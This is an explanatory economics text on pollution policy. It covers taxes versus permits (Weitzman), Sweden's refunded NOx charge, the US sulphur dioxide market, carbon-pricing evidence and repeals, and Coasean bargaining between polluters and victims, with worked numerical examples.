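If the government knew everyone's costs, it wouldn't matter whether it set a tax of $60 or issued 120 permits. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), points out that choosing the right price takes the same information as choosing the right quantity. The results differ when the government has to commit to a price or a quantity and then finds that its estimates were wrong.

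Suppose every tonne turns out to cost $15 more to cut than expected. Under the tax, the two plants cut only 60 tonnes. Under the permits, they still cut 80, and the price of a permit rises to $75. If each tonne does $60 of damage however many the plants emit, the right cut is now 60 tonnes. The tax achieves that, while the permits make the plants cut another 20 tonnes at more than $60 each, which wastes $150 in total.

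Now suppose the marginal damage rises steeply with emissions. It is $60 when the plants emit 120 tonnes and rises by $3 with each tonne above that. The right cut is then 76 tonnes. The permits cut 4 tonnes too many, which wastes $30, while the tax cuts 16 too few, which wastes $480.

Weitzman's rule generalizes this. Let *c* be how fast the marginal cost of abatement rises with each tonne cut ($0.75 for the two plants together) and *d* how fast the marginal damage rises with each tonne emitted. If both are straight lines and the surprise in costs has variance *σ*², the expected advantage of the tax is

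*σ*²(*c* − *d*) / 2*c*².

If costs are equally likely to be $15 higher or lower than expected, *σ*² is 225, and the formula gives the tax a $150 advantage in the first case and a $450 disadvantage in the second. A tax is better when abatement costs rise more steeply than damage, and permits are better when the reverse is true. Weitzman's extreme example of steeply rising damage is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight and seeing how many planes turn up would be efficient in a narrow sense, but having too few would be a disaster.

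Uncertainty about the damage does not affect whether a fixed tax or a fixed number of permits works better, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Neither policy gives firms any reason to respond to news about damage, so both perform equally badly when such news arrives.

Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere over many years, so one year's emissions add little to the total. The damage from each tonne is therefore almost the same whether this year's emissions are high or low, while the cost of cutting another tonne rises quickly as the cuts get deeper. According to Hill's *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (2024), this is why economists usually prefer carbon taxes to permits. Hill objects that this reasoning assumes regulators can assign probabilities to different possible costs and damages, which is hard to do for climate change. Governments have used both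 taxes and permits, and some set a minimum price for permits, which makes them work more like a tax.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides from combustion were acidifying Sweden's soil and over-fertilizing its water. The government had set limits for individual plants in 1988, but these were not going to reduce emissions enough. In 1992 it began charging large power stations, factories and waste incinerators 40 kronor for every kilogram they emitted. The amount emitted depends on how a fuel burns, so plants had to install equipment that measured emissions continuously. Small plants were exempt because the equipment was too expensive for them.

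A high charge on large plants alone would have put them at a disadvantage against smaller competitors. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) explains that the government avoided this by returning almost all the money to the plants that had paid it, in proportion to the useful energy each produced. If the two plants in the example produced equal amounts of energy, each would get back half of the $7,200, or $3,600. A would have paid $2,400 and so gain $1,200, while B would have paid $4,800 and so lose $1,200. The industry as a whole would lose only the cost of abatement. This helped Sweden set a high charge without strong resistance from polluters.

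The refund weakens the incentive slightly, because part of what a plant pays comes back to it. A plant that produces a share *s* of the energy gets back *s* of every extra krona, so it cuts emissions until its marginal cost is

*t*(1 − *s*).

If there were only two equal plants, that would halve the incentive. In Sweden no owner ever had more than 12 percent of the energy output, so even the largest faced at least 88 percent of the charge.

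Emissions fell from 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour of useful energy in 1992 to 205 in 2007. Most of the improvement came in the first three years. Total emissions from the plants in the scheme stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year while their energy output rose by 77 percent. The government extended the charge to smaller plants in 1996 and 1997, and the number of plants in these totals roughly doubled. The smaller plants emitted more for their size, so adding them raised the average.

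The older limits on individual plants explain little of this. *Kväveoxidavgiften* (Svärdsjö and Gustafsson, 2003), an evaluation for the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, compared those limits with the plants' actual emissions. The limits were on average 45 percent higher than the emissions, so most plants emitted well below what the law allowed.

Measurement itself seems to have helped reduce emissions. A survey of 114 plants between 1992 and 1996 found that about a third of the reductions cost little or nothing. Operators were already adjusting their boilers to burn fuel efficiently, and once they could measure nitrogen oxide emissions, they adjusted for those too. The monitoring equipment cost each plant 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year, about a fifth of the scheme's total cost.

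Another 23 percent of the cost was harm from other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, which often increase when a plant reduces its nitrogen oxides. The charge did not cover these pollutants. In total, avoiding a kilogram of nitrogen oxides cost society 25 to 40 kronor, so the policy was worthwhile if a kilogram did at least 40 kronor of damage, which was the assumption behind the charge.

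Some firms responded less than theory predicts. By 1996, pulp and paper mills were still emitting about a third more per unit of energy than would have been cheapest for them, and chemical and food plants more than twice as much. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that managers in these industries had more pressing concerns than their boilers. Power and heating plants had cut emissions slightly more than the charge alone would justify. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner note that many of these plants were publicly owned and that their operators may have cared about the environment for its own sake.

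The refund also has a drawback. It subsidizes energy production, so plants produce more than they would if they bore the full cost of their pollution. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner put this loss at only about 3 percent of the scheme's cost. In return, the charge gained supporters. Svärdsjö and Gustafsson found that the refund exceeded the charge in 2001 for 119 of the 288 boilers that had been in the scheme every year since 1997.

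### The American sulphur dioxide market

In the 1970s, the United States limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air around power stations. Electricity companies complied partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high. The air nearby improved, but the harm moved to other people, because the pollution came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

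In 1990 Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and gave their owners free allowances, each for one ton, which they could sell or save for later. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how the market began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the country. The final cap of 8.95 million tons a year was half the 1980 level. Plants measured their emissions continuously, and almost all of them complied. The fine for each ton emitted without an allowance was $2,000, far above the usual price of an allowance.

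Power stations' emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity from coal rose by 25 percent. Researchers estimate that the market reduced costs by at least 15 percent, and perhaps by as much as 90 percent, compared with rules telling plants how to cut emissions. The range is wide because the savings depend on which rules the government would otherwise have chosen.

Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions in emissions to cheaper rail freight and two-thirds to the market. The government had stopped setting freight rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half. Many plants would have switched to it even without the market. But the market left plants free to use this coal, which a rule requiring every plant to install a filter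 might not have done.

Congress had wanted to save lakes and forests from acid rain, but the lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than expected, and the ecological benefits were probably smaller than the cost. But sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in, and during the 1990s researchers learned how deadly these are. Recent estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

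By that measure the policy was a great success, but the price was still far from a Pigouvian tax. Officials had chosen the cap by looking for the point where further cuts would become much more expensive, and for a number that environmental groups would accept, not by estimating the damage. The law aimed to remove about 10 million tons a year, so even the lower estimate of the benefits comes to about $5,900 a ton. An allowance cost $273 at the 2004 auction. The benefit of cutting one more ton may differ from the average benefit of past cuts, but the gap is so large that the cap was almost certainly too loose.

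The law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten the cap on emissions. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten it through a different part of the Clean Air Act, by requiring plants in many eastern states to hand in three allowances instead of one for each ton they emitted. The price of an allowance had been rising in anticipation, and it passed $1,200 that year. Several states and electricity companies sued. The Act requires each state to prevent emissions that spoil the air in another, and the states that sued argued that unlimited trading conflicted with this duty, because a plant could buy allowances from anywhere and keep polluting the state next door.

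In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The agency's replacement rule restricted trading between states. With direct limits on states and plants, hardly anyone needed the old allowances, which sold for 56 cents each at the 2012 auction.

The court had identified a real weakness in the market, which treated all tons alike although a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released upwind of a desert. Studies found that trading had not created serious local concentrations of pollution, but one suggested that the market would have done more good if allowances had been weighted by the damage in each place. The pollution did not come back when the market collapsed. Emissions were down to 5.1 million tons by 2010, but the country had lost a cheap way of making further cuts.

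### How much carbon prices have reduced emissions

Carbon dioxide is better suited to a single price, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. But it is harder to cut, and the evidence on whether pricing has worked is more disputed.

The largest review is by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They searched 16,748 articles and found 80 that compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of emissions without one. These covered 21 schemes. In 17 of them, the price clearly reduced emissions, by 5 to 21 percent. The average reduction across all the schemes was 10.4 percent. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8 percent and the range to 4 to 15 percent.

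The corrected figures are safer to use because nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, and only about 30 percent of the estimates had enough statistical power. Many schemes have had no proper evaluation, including 18 of the 38 that were running in 2015.

Schemes with higher carbon prices did not cut emissions more. China's pilot markets cut emissions by about 13 percent with average prices below $8 a tonne, compared with about 7 percent in the EU's market at $20 and 5 percent under British Columbia's tax at $18. Price could still matter, because cutting emissions was probably cheaper in China, where other policies had made fewer of the easy cuts. Companies may also have taken a new carbon price as a sign that the government was serious. About 91 percent of the variation in prices was between schemes, so the review provides little evidence about what happens when one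 country raises its own price. Studies of fuel prices provide better evidence, and they find that a 1 percent price rise reduces fuel use by 0.31 to 0.85 percent in the long run.

Green (2021), in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most carbon prices reduce emissions by only 0 to 2 percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues describe their own figures as substantially larger and criticize Green for lacking a clear method for combining the studies.

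Much of the difference between the two reviews' estimates comes from the units. Green reports reductions per year, while the later review reports how far emissions were below the level expected without a price. A scheme that lowers emissions by 10 percent over seven years has reduced them by about 1.5 percent a year, which is within Green's range. Green also often spreads a reduction in emissions from power stations or factories over a whole economy. The reviews do disagree about taxes and permits, with Green finding that taxes have worked slightly better and the later review finding no reliable difference.

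They also judge success by different standards. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues look at whether emissions were lower than they would have been without the carbon price, while Green looks at whether the cuts are close to what countries need. Green cites an estimate that the average large economy would have to cut emissions by 11.3 percent a year to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and no carbon price has come close to that. Green adds that firms have mostly responded by changing fuels and saving energy, which will not be enough to eliminate emissions. The later review is slightly more encouraging because studies covering longer periods found larger reductions, as one would expect if new equipment takes years to plan and build.

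### Low prices and exemptions

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, which cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, twice what it was ten years ago. Averaged over all emissions, including the 71 percent with no direct price, it is about $6.

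Green cites damage estimates from 2017 to 2019 that range from about $50 a tonne to more than $400. Carbon prices average $68 in Europe and Central Asia, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, but are well below that range in most of the rest of the world. The World Bank warns that prices in different countries are not directly comparable, because the schemes cover different emissions and compensate firms differently.

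A price that is too low can still bring much of the benefit. If the government charged the two plants $15 a tonne instead of $60, they would cut 20 tonnes instead of 80. Those would be the 20 tonnes that are cheapest to cut, so cutting them would cost $150 in all and prevent $1,200 of damage. The net gain of $1,050 is more than two-fifths of the $2,400 that the $60 tax would bring. A government that cannot get the right price through parliament therefore has good reason to accept a lower one, as long as it doesn't treat the problem as solved.

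Exemptions are more wasteful. If plant B were exempt, plant A would have to make all 80 tonnes of cuts itself, which would take a tax of $80 and cost $3,200, eliminating the entire advantage over equal cuts. Real schemes leave out many emissions. According to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) page, a carbon price applied to more than half of the power sector's emissions in 2025, and coverage varied in other sectors. S&P Global reported in June 2025 that agricultural emissions were not yet priced anywhere. Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge exempted cement works, refineries, mines and glassmakers, on the grounds that it would cost them too much.

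An exemption weakens the incentive to cut emissions if it grows with a plant's emissions, but not if it is a fixed amount. If a plant gets 60 free permits however much it emits, each extra tonne still costs it the full price, because it has to buy another permit or has one fewer to sell. If a government instead charges $60 a tonne and exempts 60 percent of the plant's emissions, an extra tonne costs only $24. With a 95 percent exemption, it costs $3. South Africa's carbon tax started with tax-free allowances of 60 to 95 percent.

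### Emissions that move elsewhere

A carbon price in one place can drive production and its emissions to another, which economists call leakage. The risk is particularly high for electricity, because a power station just across the border may be able to supply the same customers through the same wires.

In 2009 a group of north-eastern American states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit market for power stations that the surrounding states did not have. A study by Fell and Maniloff (2018), which Green cites, found that the initiative cut carbon dioxide emissions in its member states by 8.8 million tonnes a year, but that emissions in the surrounding states rose by 4.5 million tonnes, so about half of the emissions cut had moved there.

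This scheme also had the largest reduction in the 2024 meta-analysis, 21 percent, at an average price of only $3 a tonne. But it began just as shale gas was making coal cheap to replace, and the estimate shrinks after correction for publication bias. Cheap gas probably caused part of the apparent reduction, and the neighbours' extra emissions probably offset another part. Most studies don't try to measure leakage, so other schemes may also look more effective than they are.

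Governments often respond by giving free permits to industries that compete with foreign firms. This helps the domestic firms stay in business, but governments lose revenue, and the firms have an incentive to exaggerate how likely they are to leave.

### Repeal

The bill that created the sulphur dioxide market passed the US Senate in 1990 by 89 votes to 11, with a Republican president's support. In 2009 a bill for a national carbon market passed the House of Representatives by 219 to 212, with only 4 percent of Republicans in favour, and the Senate gave up on its own version the next year. Opponents called the policy "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives attacked a method that their own side had pioneered and that had an excellent record.

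Carbon taxes have fared no better in some places. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it. Voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018, after fossil fuel companies spent heavily against it. In France, raising fuel taxes while cutting taxes for the rich set off the yellow vest protests.

Canada's consumer carbon charge had a design that many economists would recommend. It began at $20 a tonne in 2019, rose every year, and was due to reach $170 in 2030. The government returned most of the money to households as a rebate that did not depend on how much fuel they used. A family that drove less paid less and received the same rebate, so it still had an incentive to save fuel.

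ESG Today's *Carney Eliminates Canada's Consumer Carbon Tax* reports that Mark Carney abolished the tax in his first act as prime minister, though he had championed it in the past. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had long campaigned against it at a time of high inflation. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) sets the rate at zero from that date but keeps a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. H2 Bulletin reports that worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 percent in 2025, largely because of Canada's decision.

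At the end, the charge was 17.61 cents on a litre of petrol, according to Narcity's *Everything you need to know about gas prices & rebates*, or about $8.80 on a 50-litre tank. The final rebate for a family of four in Ontario was $302, equal to the charge on about 1,700 litres. The charge also applied to heating fuel and raised the price of other goods, so these figures don't show who gained overall. But drivers paid the charge every time they filled up, while the rebate was deposited in their bank accounts only occasionally, so many people may well have noticed only the charge.

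Sweden also gave the money back, and its nitrogen oxide charge lasted, probably in part because it applied to a few hundred plants whose managers could calculate exactly how much they had gained or lost. Canada's decision to drop the carbon price for households and keep it for industry fits the same pattern. Households there no longer pay the federal charge on petrol and heating fuel, although a tonne of carbon dioxide from a car does the same harm as one from a factory.

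### When nobody knows the damage

Even a government with no political worries would have trouble setting the right carbon tax when estimates of the damage differ by a factor of eight. Firms may have useful information of their own, but a fixed tax gives them no reason to act on it.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a payment that depends on how things turn out. Each firm chooses an action *aᵢ*, such as how much to invest in clean technology. The average across all firms is *A*. Later, everyone observes an overall outcome Ω, which might be total emissions or the change in temperature. Each firm then receives

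(*aᵢ* − *A*) × *p*(Ω),

where the regulator has announced in advance what the price *p* will be for every possible outcome. A firm that did more than the average receives money, and one that did less pays.

Suppose three firms cut their emissions by 10, 20 and 30 tonnes, so the average cut is 20. If the outcome is bad and the price is $50 a tonne, the first firm pays $500, the third receives $500, and the second neither pays nor receives anything. If the outcome is mild and the price is $10 a tonne, the first firm pays $100 and the third receives it. The differences from the average always add up to zero, so the scheme neither needs government money nor raises any.

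A firm must decide before it knows the price, so it cuts until the marginal cost equals the price it expects. If its engineers or scientists think the damage will be severe, it expects a high price and cuts more. The regulator sets the price at each outcome, *p*(Ω), equal to the value to society of a small further cut, so a firm forecasting its own payments also forecasts the damage, without having to reveal what it knows. Andrei and Garlappi prove that, in their model, no scheme can do better unless firms pass their information to a central authority, and that a tax based only on public information does worse.

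Sweden's refund had part of this structure. A plant gained or lost money depending on whether its emissions per unit of energy were below or above the average. The price per kilogram was fixed, so the new element is a price that changes with the outcome.

The regulator still has to know how firms' actions affect the outcome and how much society values each result. For climate change, those are two of the hardest things to agree on. The outcome may also take decades to appear, and a firm that owes money may no longer exist by then. The scheme looks more practical for harms that show up within a year or two, such as damage to a lake.

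Andrei and Garlappi also argue that firms choosing before they knew their own circumstances would vote unanimously for the scheme over any based only on public information. But in their model every firm shares in the social benefit of a better outcome, so the harm is a mutual external cost, like overfishing. The owners of mills upstream of a town would not share in that benefit, so they would not have this reason to vote for the scheme. And because all the payments are between firms, none of the money would reach the town.

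## When can polluters and victims settle the matter by bargaining?

Polluters and victims can usually settle by bargaining when there are few of them, the law is clear about who has the right to do what, and each side knows roughly what the other stands to lose. When a harm falls on many people, they rarely manage to bargain as a group unless somebody acts for them, such as a lawyer, a large company or a government.

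Coasean bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is private negotiation in which those who cause a harm and those who suffer it pay one another to change the amount of harm. Under a pollution tax, the government sets the price and collects the money. Bargaining gives the victims a say in the outcome, but they may have to pay for it.

### Coase's straying cattle

Coase imagined a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and destroy some of the farmer's crop, which sells for $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. Adding a third steer therefore costs the farmer $3.

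Suppose the first two steers are worth keeping whatever the law says, and a third would bring in a profit of $2 but cause the farmer $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for damage, the third steer isn't worth keeping. If the cattle-raiser doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the cattle-raiser will accept anything above $2. The herd is the same size either way, because turning down $3 costs the cattle-raiser as much as paying $3 in damages. If the third steer brought in $4, the cattle-raiser would keep it under both laws, because $4 is more than either the damages or the most the farmer would offer.

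By bargaining, the two sides can also reach solutions that a duty to pay for damage would miss. Suppose the farmer has a plot that costs $10 to cultivate and yields $12 of crops, of which the cattle destroy $3. If the cattle-raiser pays for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though the surviving $9 of crops is worth less than it cost to grow. The cattle-raiser could instead pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the plot empty, and both would be 50 cents better off. If the herd grew to four steers that would do $10 of damage a year, they could put up a fence for $9 a year instead.

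### Who causes the harm

Coase used English court cases to illustrate his point that harm is reciprocal, because sparing one side hurts the other. The confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor had used one of his mortars in the same place for more than 60 years. It became a nuisance only when the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. In another case from the 1870s, a householder's chimneys began sending smoke back into his house after the neighbours built a high wall beside them. A jury blamed the neighbours, but the appeal judges blamed the householder for lighting fires. Coase thought both sides had caused the problem, since removing either the wall or the fires would have ended it.

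This is a good reason not to assume that the polluter should always change, but it is a weaker guide to who should pay. Coase was asking which arrangement would produce the most value, "questions of equity apart". The stench on the bridge at Lewiston bothered people only because they were there, but that hardly justifies making them pay. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) traces much of the hostility to Coase's argument to the fear that people would use it to make victims pay. Coase argued that, under certain conditions, the amount of harm will be the same whoever pays, not that victims should pay.

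### The theorem and its assumptions

The economist George Stigler coined the name "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook, for an idea Coase had not intended as a theorem. Stigler had heard Coase defend it one evening to a room of sceptical Chicago economists. Stigler recounted a vote of twenty to one against Coase at the start and twenty-one to none in favour at the end. No vote took place, but Coase thought the story captured the mood.

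Economists have since stated the theorem in dozens of ways, most of which make one or both of two claims. The efficiency claim is that rational people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal right. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same outcome whoever has the right, so the law affects only who pays whom.

These claims assume that there are no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the parties, reaching an agreement and enforcing it. Medema shows that this assumption has to cover the cost of information too, so everybody must already know what a deal is worth to everybody else. The law must also specify exactly who holds which rights. The invariance claim further requires that lack of money doesn't limit what people can offer, and that becoming richer or poorer doesn't change how much they value what they are bargaining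 over, such as clean air.

No real policy problem meets all these conditions, and Medema recommends treating the theorem as a benchmark. If a bargain fails, checking which conditions were unmet may help explain why.

Coase spent about two-thirds of his article on what happens when bargaining is costly. People then trade legal rights only if the gain exceeds the cost of making the deal. Otherwise the rights stay where the law put them, so a court's decision can determine how much harm there is. Coase compared having one firm take over both the polluter's and the victim's activities, having the government regulate them, and leaving the problem alone. He thought economists tended to overestimate the benefits of regulation, but that it was particularly likely to help with problems like smoke, which affect many people. He wanted economists to compare how markets, firms and governments handle such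 problems in practice, because "all solutions have costs".

Libecap (2016), in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities*, argues that government intervention can be costly because officials often depend on lobby groups for information and don't bear the consequences of bad decisions. He finds bargaining most promising for land, which stays in one place and is easy to measure and fence off. Air and ocean fish are much harder to divide into private property. He also counts tradable permits as Coasean exchange, but in most permit markets polluters trade with each other and the victims take no part.

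### A factory with one victim

Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of damage a year, and the factory could prevent all of it for $50,000 a year. If the whole loss falls on one hotel, the two owners should be able to make a deal. If the factory has the right to pollute, the hotel can pay it to stop the smoke, and any payment between $50,000 and $100,000 leaves both better off. If the hotel has the right to clean air, it would want at least $100,000 to put up with the smoke, so the factory spends the $50,000 itself and the smoke stops in this case too.

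If the fix cost $150,000, the smoke would continue whether or not the hotel had a right to clean air. A hotel without that right would not pay $150,000 to avoid a $100,000 loss. If the hotel had the right, the factory could pay it between $100,000 and $150,000 for permission to keep polluting.

The deal can fail if one side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose the factory has the right to pollute, and the hotel knows only that the fix costs either $50,000 or $90,000, with equal probability. If the hotel makes a single offer of $90,000, the factory will certainly accept, and the hotel gains $10,000. If it offers $50,000, it has an even chance of gaining $50,000, or $25,000 on average. A hotel that wants the highest average gain makes the low offer. If the fix costs $90,000, the factory turns the offer down and the smoke continues, even though the fix would have saved the hotel $100,000.

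Bargaining may help, but it can't solve the problem completely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when both sides have private information about something indivisible, no voluntary bargaining procedure can generally guarantee an efficient outcome. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page later found that the failures favour whoever holds the right, with too much pollution if the polluter holds it and too much abatement if the victim does.

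### The same factory with a hundred victims

Now suppose that the $100,000 loss falls on 100 residents, who each lose $1,000. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents could each pay $500 towards the $50,000 fix and be $500 better off. But a resident who pays nothing while the others cover the cost would be $1,000 better off. Enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it is called free-riding.

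The residents could try to prevent this by agreeing that nobody pays unless everybody does. That would work if they all believed it, because each would then expect the smoke to continue if they refused. But if one person refused, the other 99 would still have good reason to pay, since $50,000 would prevent $99,000 of harm to them. Someone might therefore refuse, expecting the others to pay anyway.

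*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) separates the decision to join the talks from the talks themselves. Suppose the residents who come to a meeting always bargain efficiently. At least 51 have to come for a deal to be worthwhile, because 50 would spend $50,000 to save themselves $50,000. If exactly 51 come, they each pay about $980 for a net gain of about $20, while the 49 who stayed at home gain $1,000 each. None of the 51 wants to leave, since the deal would then collapse. If 60 come, however, each would do better by staying at home and letting the other 59 pay.

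It is hard to see how the residents would agree on which 51 should attend. If they all chose to attend with the same probability, the only nonzero probability that would leave each of them indifferent between going and staying home is about 2 percent, so two people would turn up on average. Dixit and Olson find that outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. In this example, no one would attend if each resident valued their evening at more than $20.

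*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Bargaining is efficient between two parties, but with three or more it can fail if people are free to stay out. The hotel in the earlier example could not gain by staying out, because then there would be no deal. But each of the 100 residents can stay out and hope that the others will make a deal. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest that collective ownership can sometimes solve this problem. If the town council negotiated for everyone and could charge every household $500, no household could free-ride.

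Another solution is to give the residents the right to clean air. The factory would then have to pay them at least $100,000 to accept the smoke, so it would spend $50,000 on the fix instead, and the residents wouldn't need to organise. But if the fix cost $150,000, the factory would pay the residents up to that amount for their permission. If 99 accepted $1,000 each, the last could demand as much as $51,000. Each resident would like to be last, so the talks could drag on or collapse. Giving the right to the larger group therefore works best when preventing the harm costs less than putting up with it.

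When the victims have little money, the outcome can also depend on who holds the legal right. Suppose the smoke does $1,000 of harm to each of the 100 residents, but each can afford to pay only $300. Even if they all contributed that much, they would raise $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 fix, so a factory with the right to pollute would keep polluting. If the residents had the right to clean air instead, the factory would install the fix because buying their permission would cost more.

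This contradicts the invariance claim, but whether it contradicts the efficiency claim depends on how efficiency is defined. If an outcome is efficient when no voluntary deal would leave both sides better off, the smoke is efficient, because the residents can't offer enough to make the factory agree. Yet the smoke does $100,000 of harm that $50,000 would prevent. Borrowing might help fishermen, who could repay a loan from their larger catch. It would do less for people whose loss is illness or a bad smell, because ending that loss wouldn't give them money to repay the loan.

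### Bargaining in the laboratory

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the first well-known test of the Coase theorem in 1982. They put people in groups of two or three and gave one or two members the right to choose how much money everyone received. The others could offer to share their earnings in return for a different choice, and the experimenters enforced any agreement. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*, report that when everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, 89.5 percent of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when people knew less or shared the right.

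Many people who held the right split the money evenly, although they could have demanded more. This made it hard to know whether the groups wanted an efficient result or a fair one. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee changed the design in 1985 so that each person would gain by cooperating, and 97 percent of the results were efficient. Participants also stopped splitting the money evenly once they felt they had earned their rights or understood them better, as a company's lawyers probably would.

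Later experiments were more realistic. In one, the losing side had to hold a foul-tasting liquid in their mouths for 20 seconds, and 38 of 40 trials still ended efficiently. Hoffman and Spitzer also found that groups of up to 38 people did about as well as small ones, and argued from this that judges should assume disputes of that size can be settled by agreement.

Bargaining experiments may overstate how easily polluters and victims can reach a deal. Unlike participants in some experiments, residents affected by smoke don't start out in the same room, knowing what everyone stands to gain, with an experimenter to enforce the agreement. Deryugina and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which transaction costs and time limits made efficient outcomes less likely, while information and talking face to face made them more likely. Medema reports mixed results when people had private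 information. In one such experiment, by McKelvey and Page, bargaining broke down more often and the result depended substantially on who held the right.

Bargaining may not require clear legal rights. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that such rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. In other experiments, uncertainty about who held the right encouraged people to settle. Outside the laboratory, however, Deryugina and colleagues find that disagreement about rights is a major reason disputes end up in court. One explanation may be that an unclear right matters little when people are dividing a small sum once, whereas a company that concedes a point to one neighbour may have to concede it to many others.

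The endowment effect is a further problem for the invariance claim. People tend to demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. In a study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), this made participants reluctant to trade even ordinary goods. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later argued that some of the gap came from participants misunderstanding the task. But a review of many studies found that the gap is real, shrinks with experience, and is larger for the environment, health and safety than for ordinary goods.

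For example, each of the factory's 100 neighbours might pay at most $400 for clean air but want at least $1,500 to give it up. If the factory had the right to pollute, the neighbours would offer no more than $40,000 between them, and the smoke would continue. If the neighbours had the right to clean air, they would want at least $150,000, and the factory would spend $50,000 on the fix instead. The result is the same as when each neighbour could afford only $300, but here they could have plenty of money. Few people have ever bought or sold the air around their homes, so trading is unlikely to have narrowed the gap between what they would pay and what they would accept.

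### How many oil companies can agree

Oil companies that drill into the same reservoir face a problem similar to overfishing. Each company owns the oil it brings to the surface, so it has a reason to pump before its neighbours do. Pumping too fast can waste the reservoir's natural pressure and leave behind oil that slower pumping would have recovered. The companies could avoid this by limiting how much each may pump, or through unitization, in which one operator runs the whole field and the owners share the proceeds.

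*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) examines attempts to limit production. According to a summary by Deryugina and colleagues, groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement among themselves, while groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in. Larger groups reached no agreement, partly because some companies had enough political influence to block state action.

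These numbers come from a small set of oil fields and may not apply to other disputes. They are still discouraging, because oil companies are better placed to bargain than residents near a factory. The companies have lawyers and engineers, and they already know their neighbours. They also harm one another, so they could all gain from an agreement. But they often disagree about how to share the gain. A company with a good part of the field wants a larger share than one with a poor part, and each company knows more about its own wells than the others do.

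Unitization has been difficult for the same reason. As late as 1975, only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil production and 20 percent of Texas's came from fields fully under joint operation. MacDonald's *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation* describes Oklahoma's unitization law as the most liberal of any major oil state and Texas's as the most restrictive. A law that lets most of a field's owners bind the rest makes it harder for an owner to hold out for a better share. That may explain some of the difference between the two states, but their patterns of land ownership also differ.

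### Settlements over real pollution

Deryugina and colleagues searched for cases of Coasean bargaining over environmental problems. They found relatively few, possibly because nobody records private deals unless they are newsworthy. Successful deals are also easier to find than talks that never began, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often bargaining works. But the cases do show how some people managed to bargain even when many parties were involved.

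| Case | Who paid | Who held the right | Who organised the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheshire, Ohio | The polluter | Unclear, but the residents could threaten to sue | The power company and the town's lawyers |
| Vittel, France | The victim | The farmers, who were within the legal limit | The water company |
| The Rhine | Both sides at first, later mostly the polluters | In practice, the countries upstream | National governments |
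| New York City | The victim | Landowners upstream | The city government |

In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, a village next to one of its coal-fired power stations, and the 221 residents left. People had raised concerns about how the plant's fly ash affected their health. The company paid well above market value. Nobody had filed a lawsuit, but lawyers negotiating for the town had threatened one. That threat had some force because the plant was nearby and obvious. Suing is harder when many firms caused the harm.

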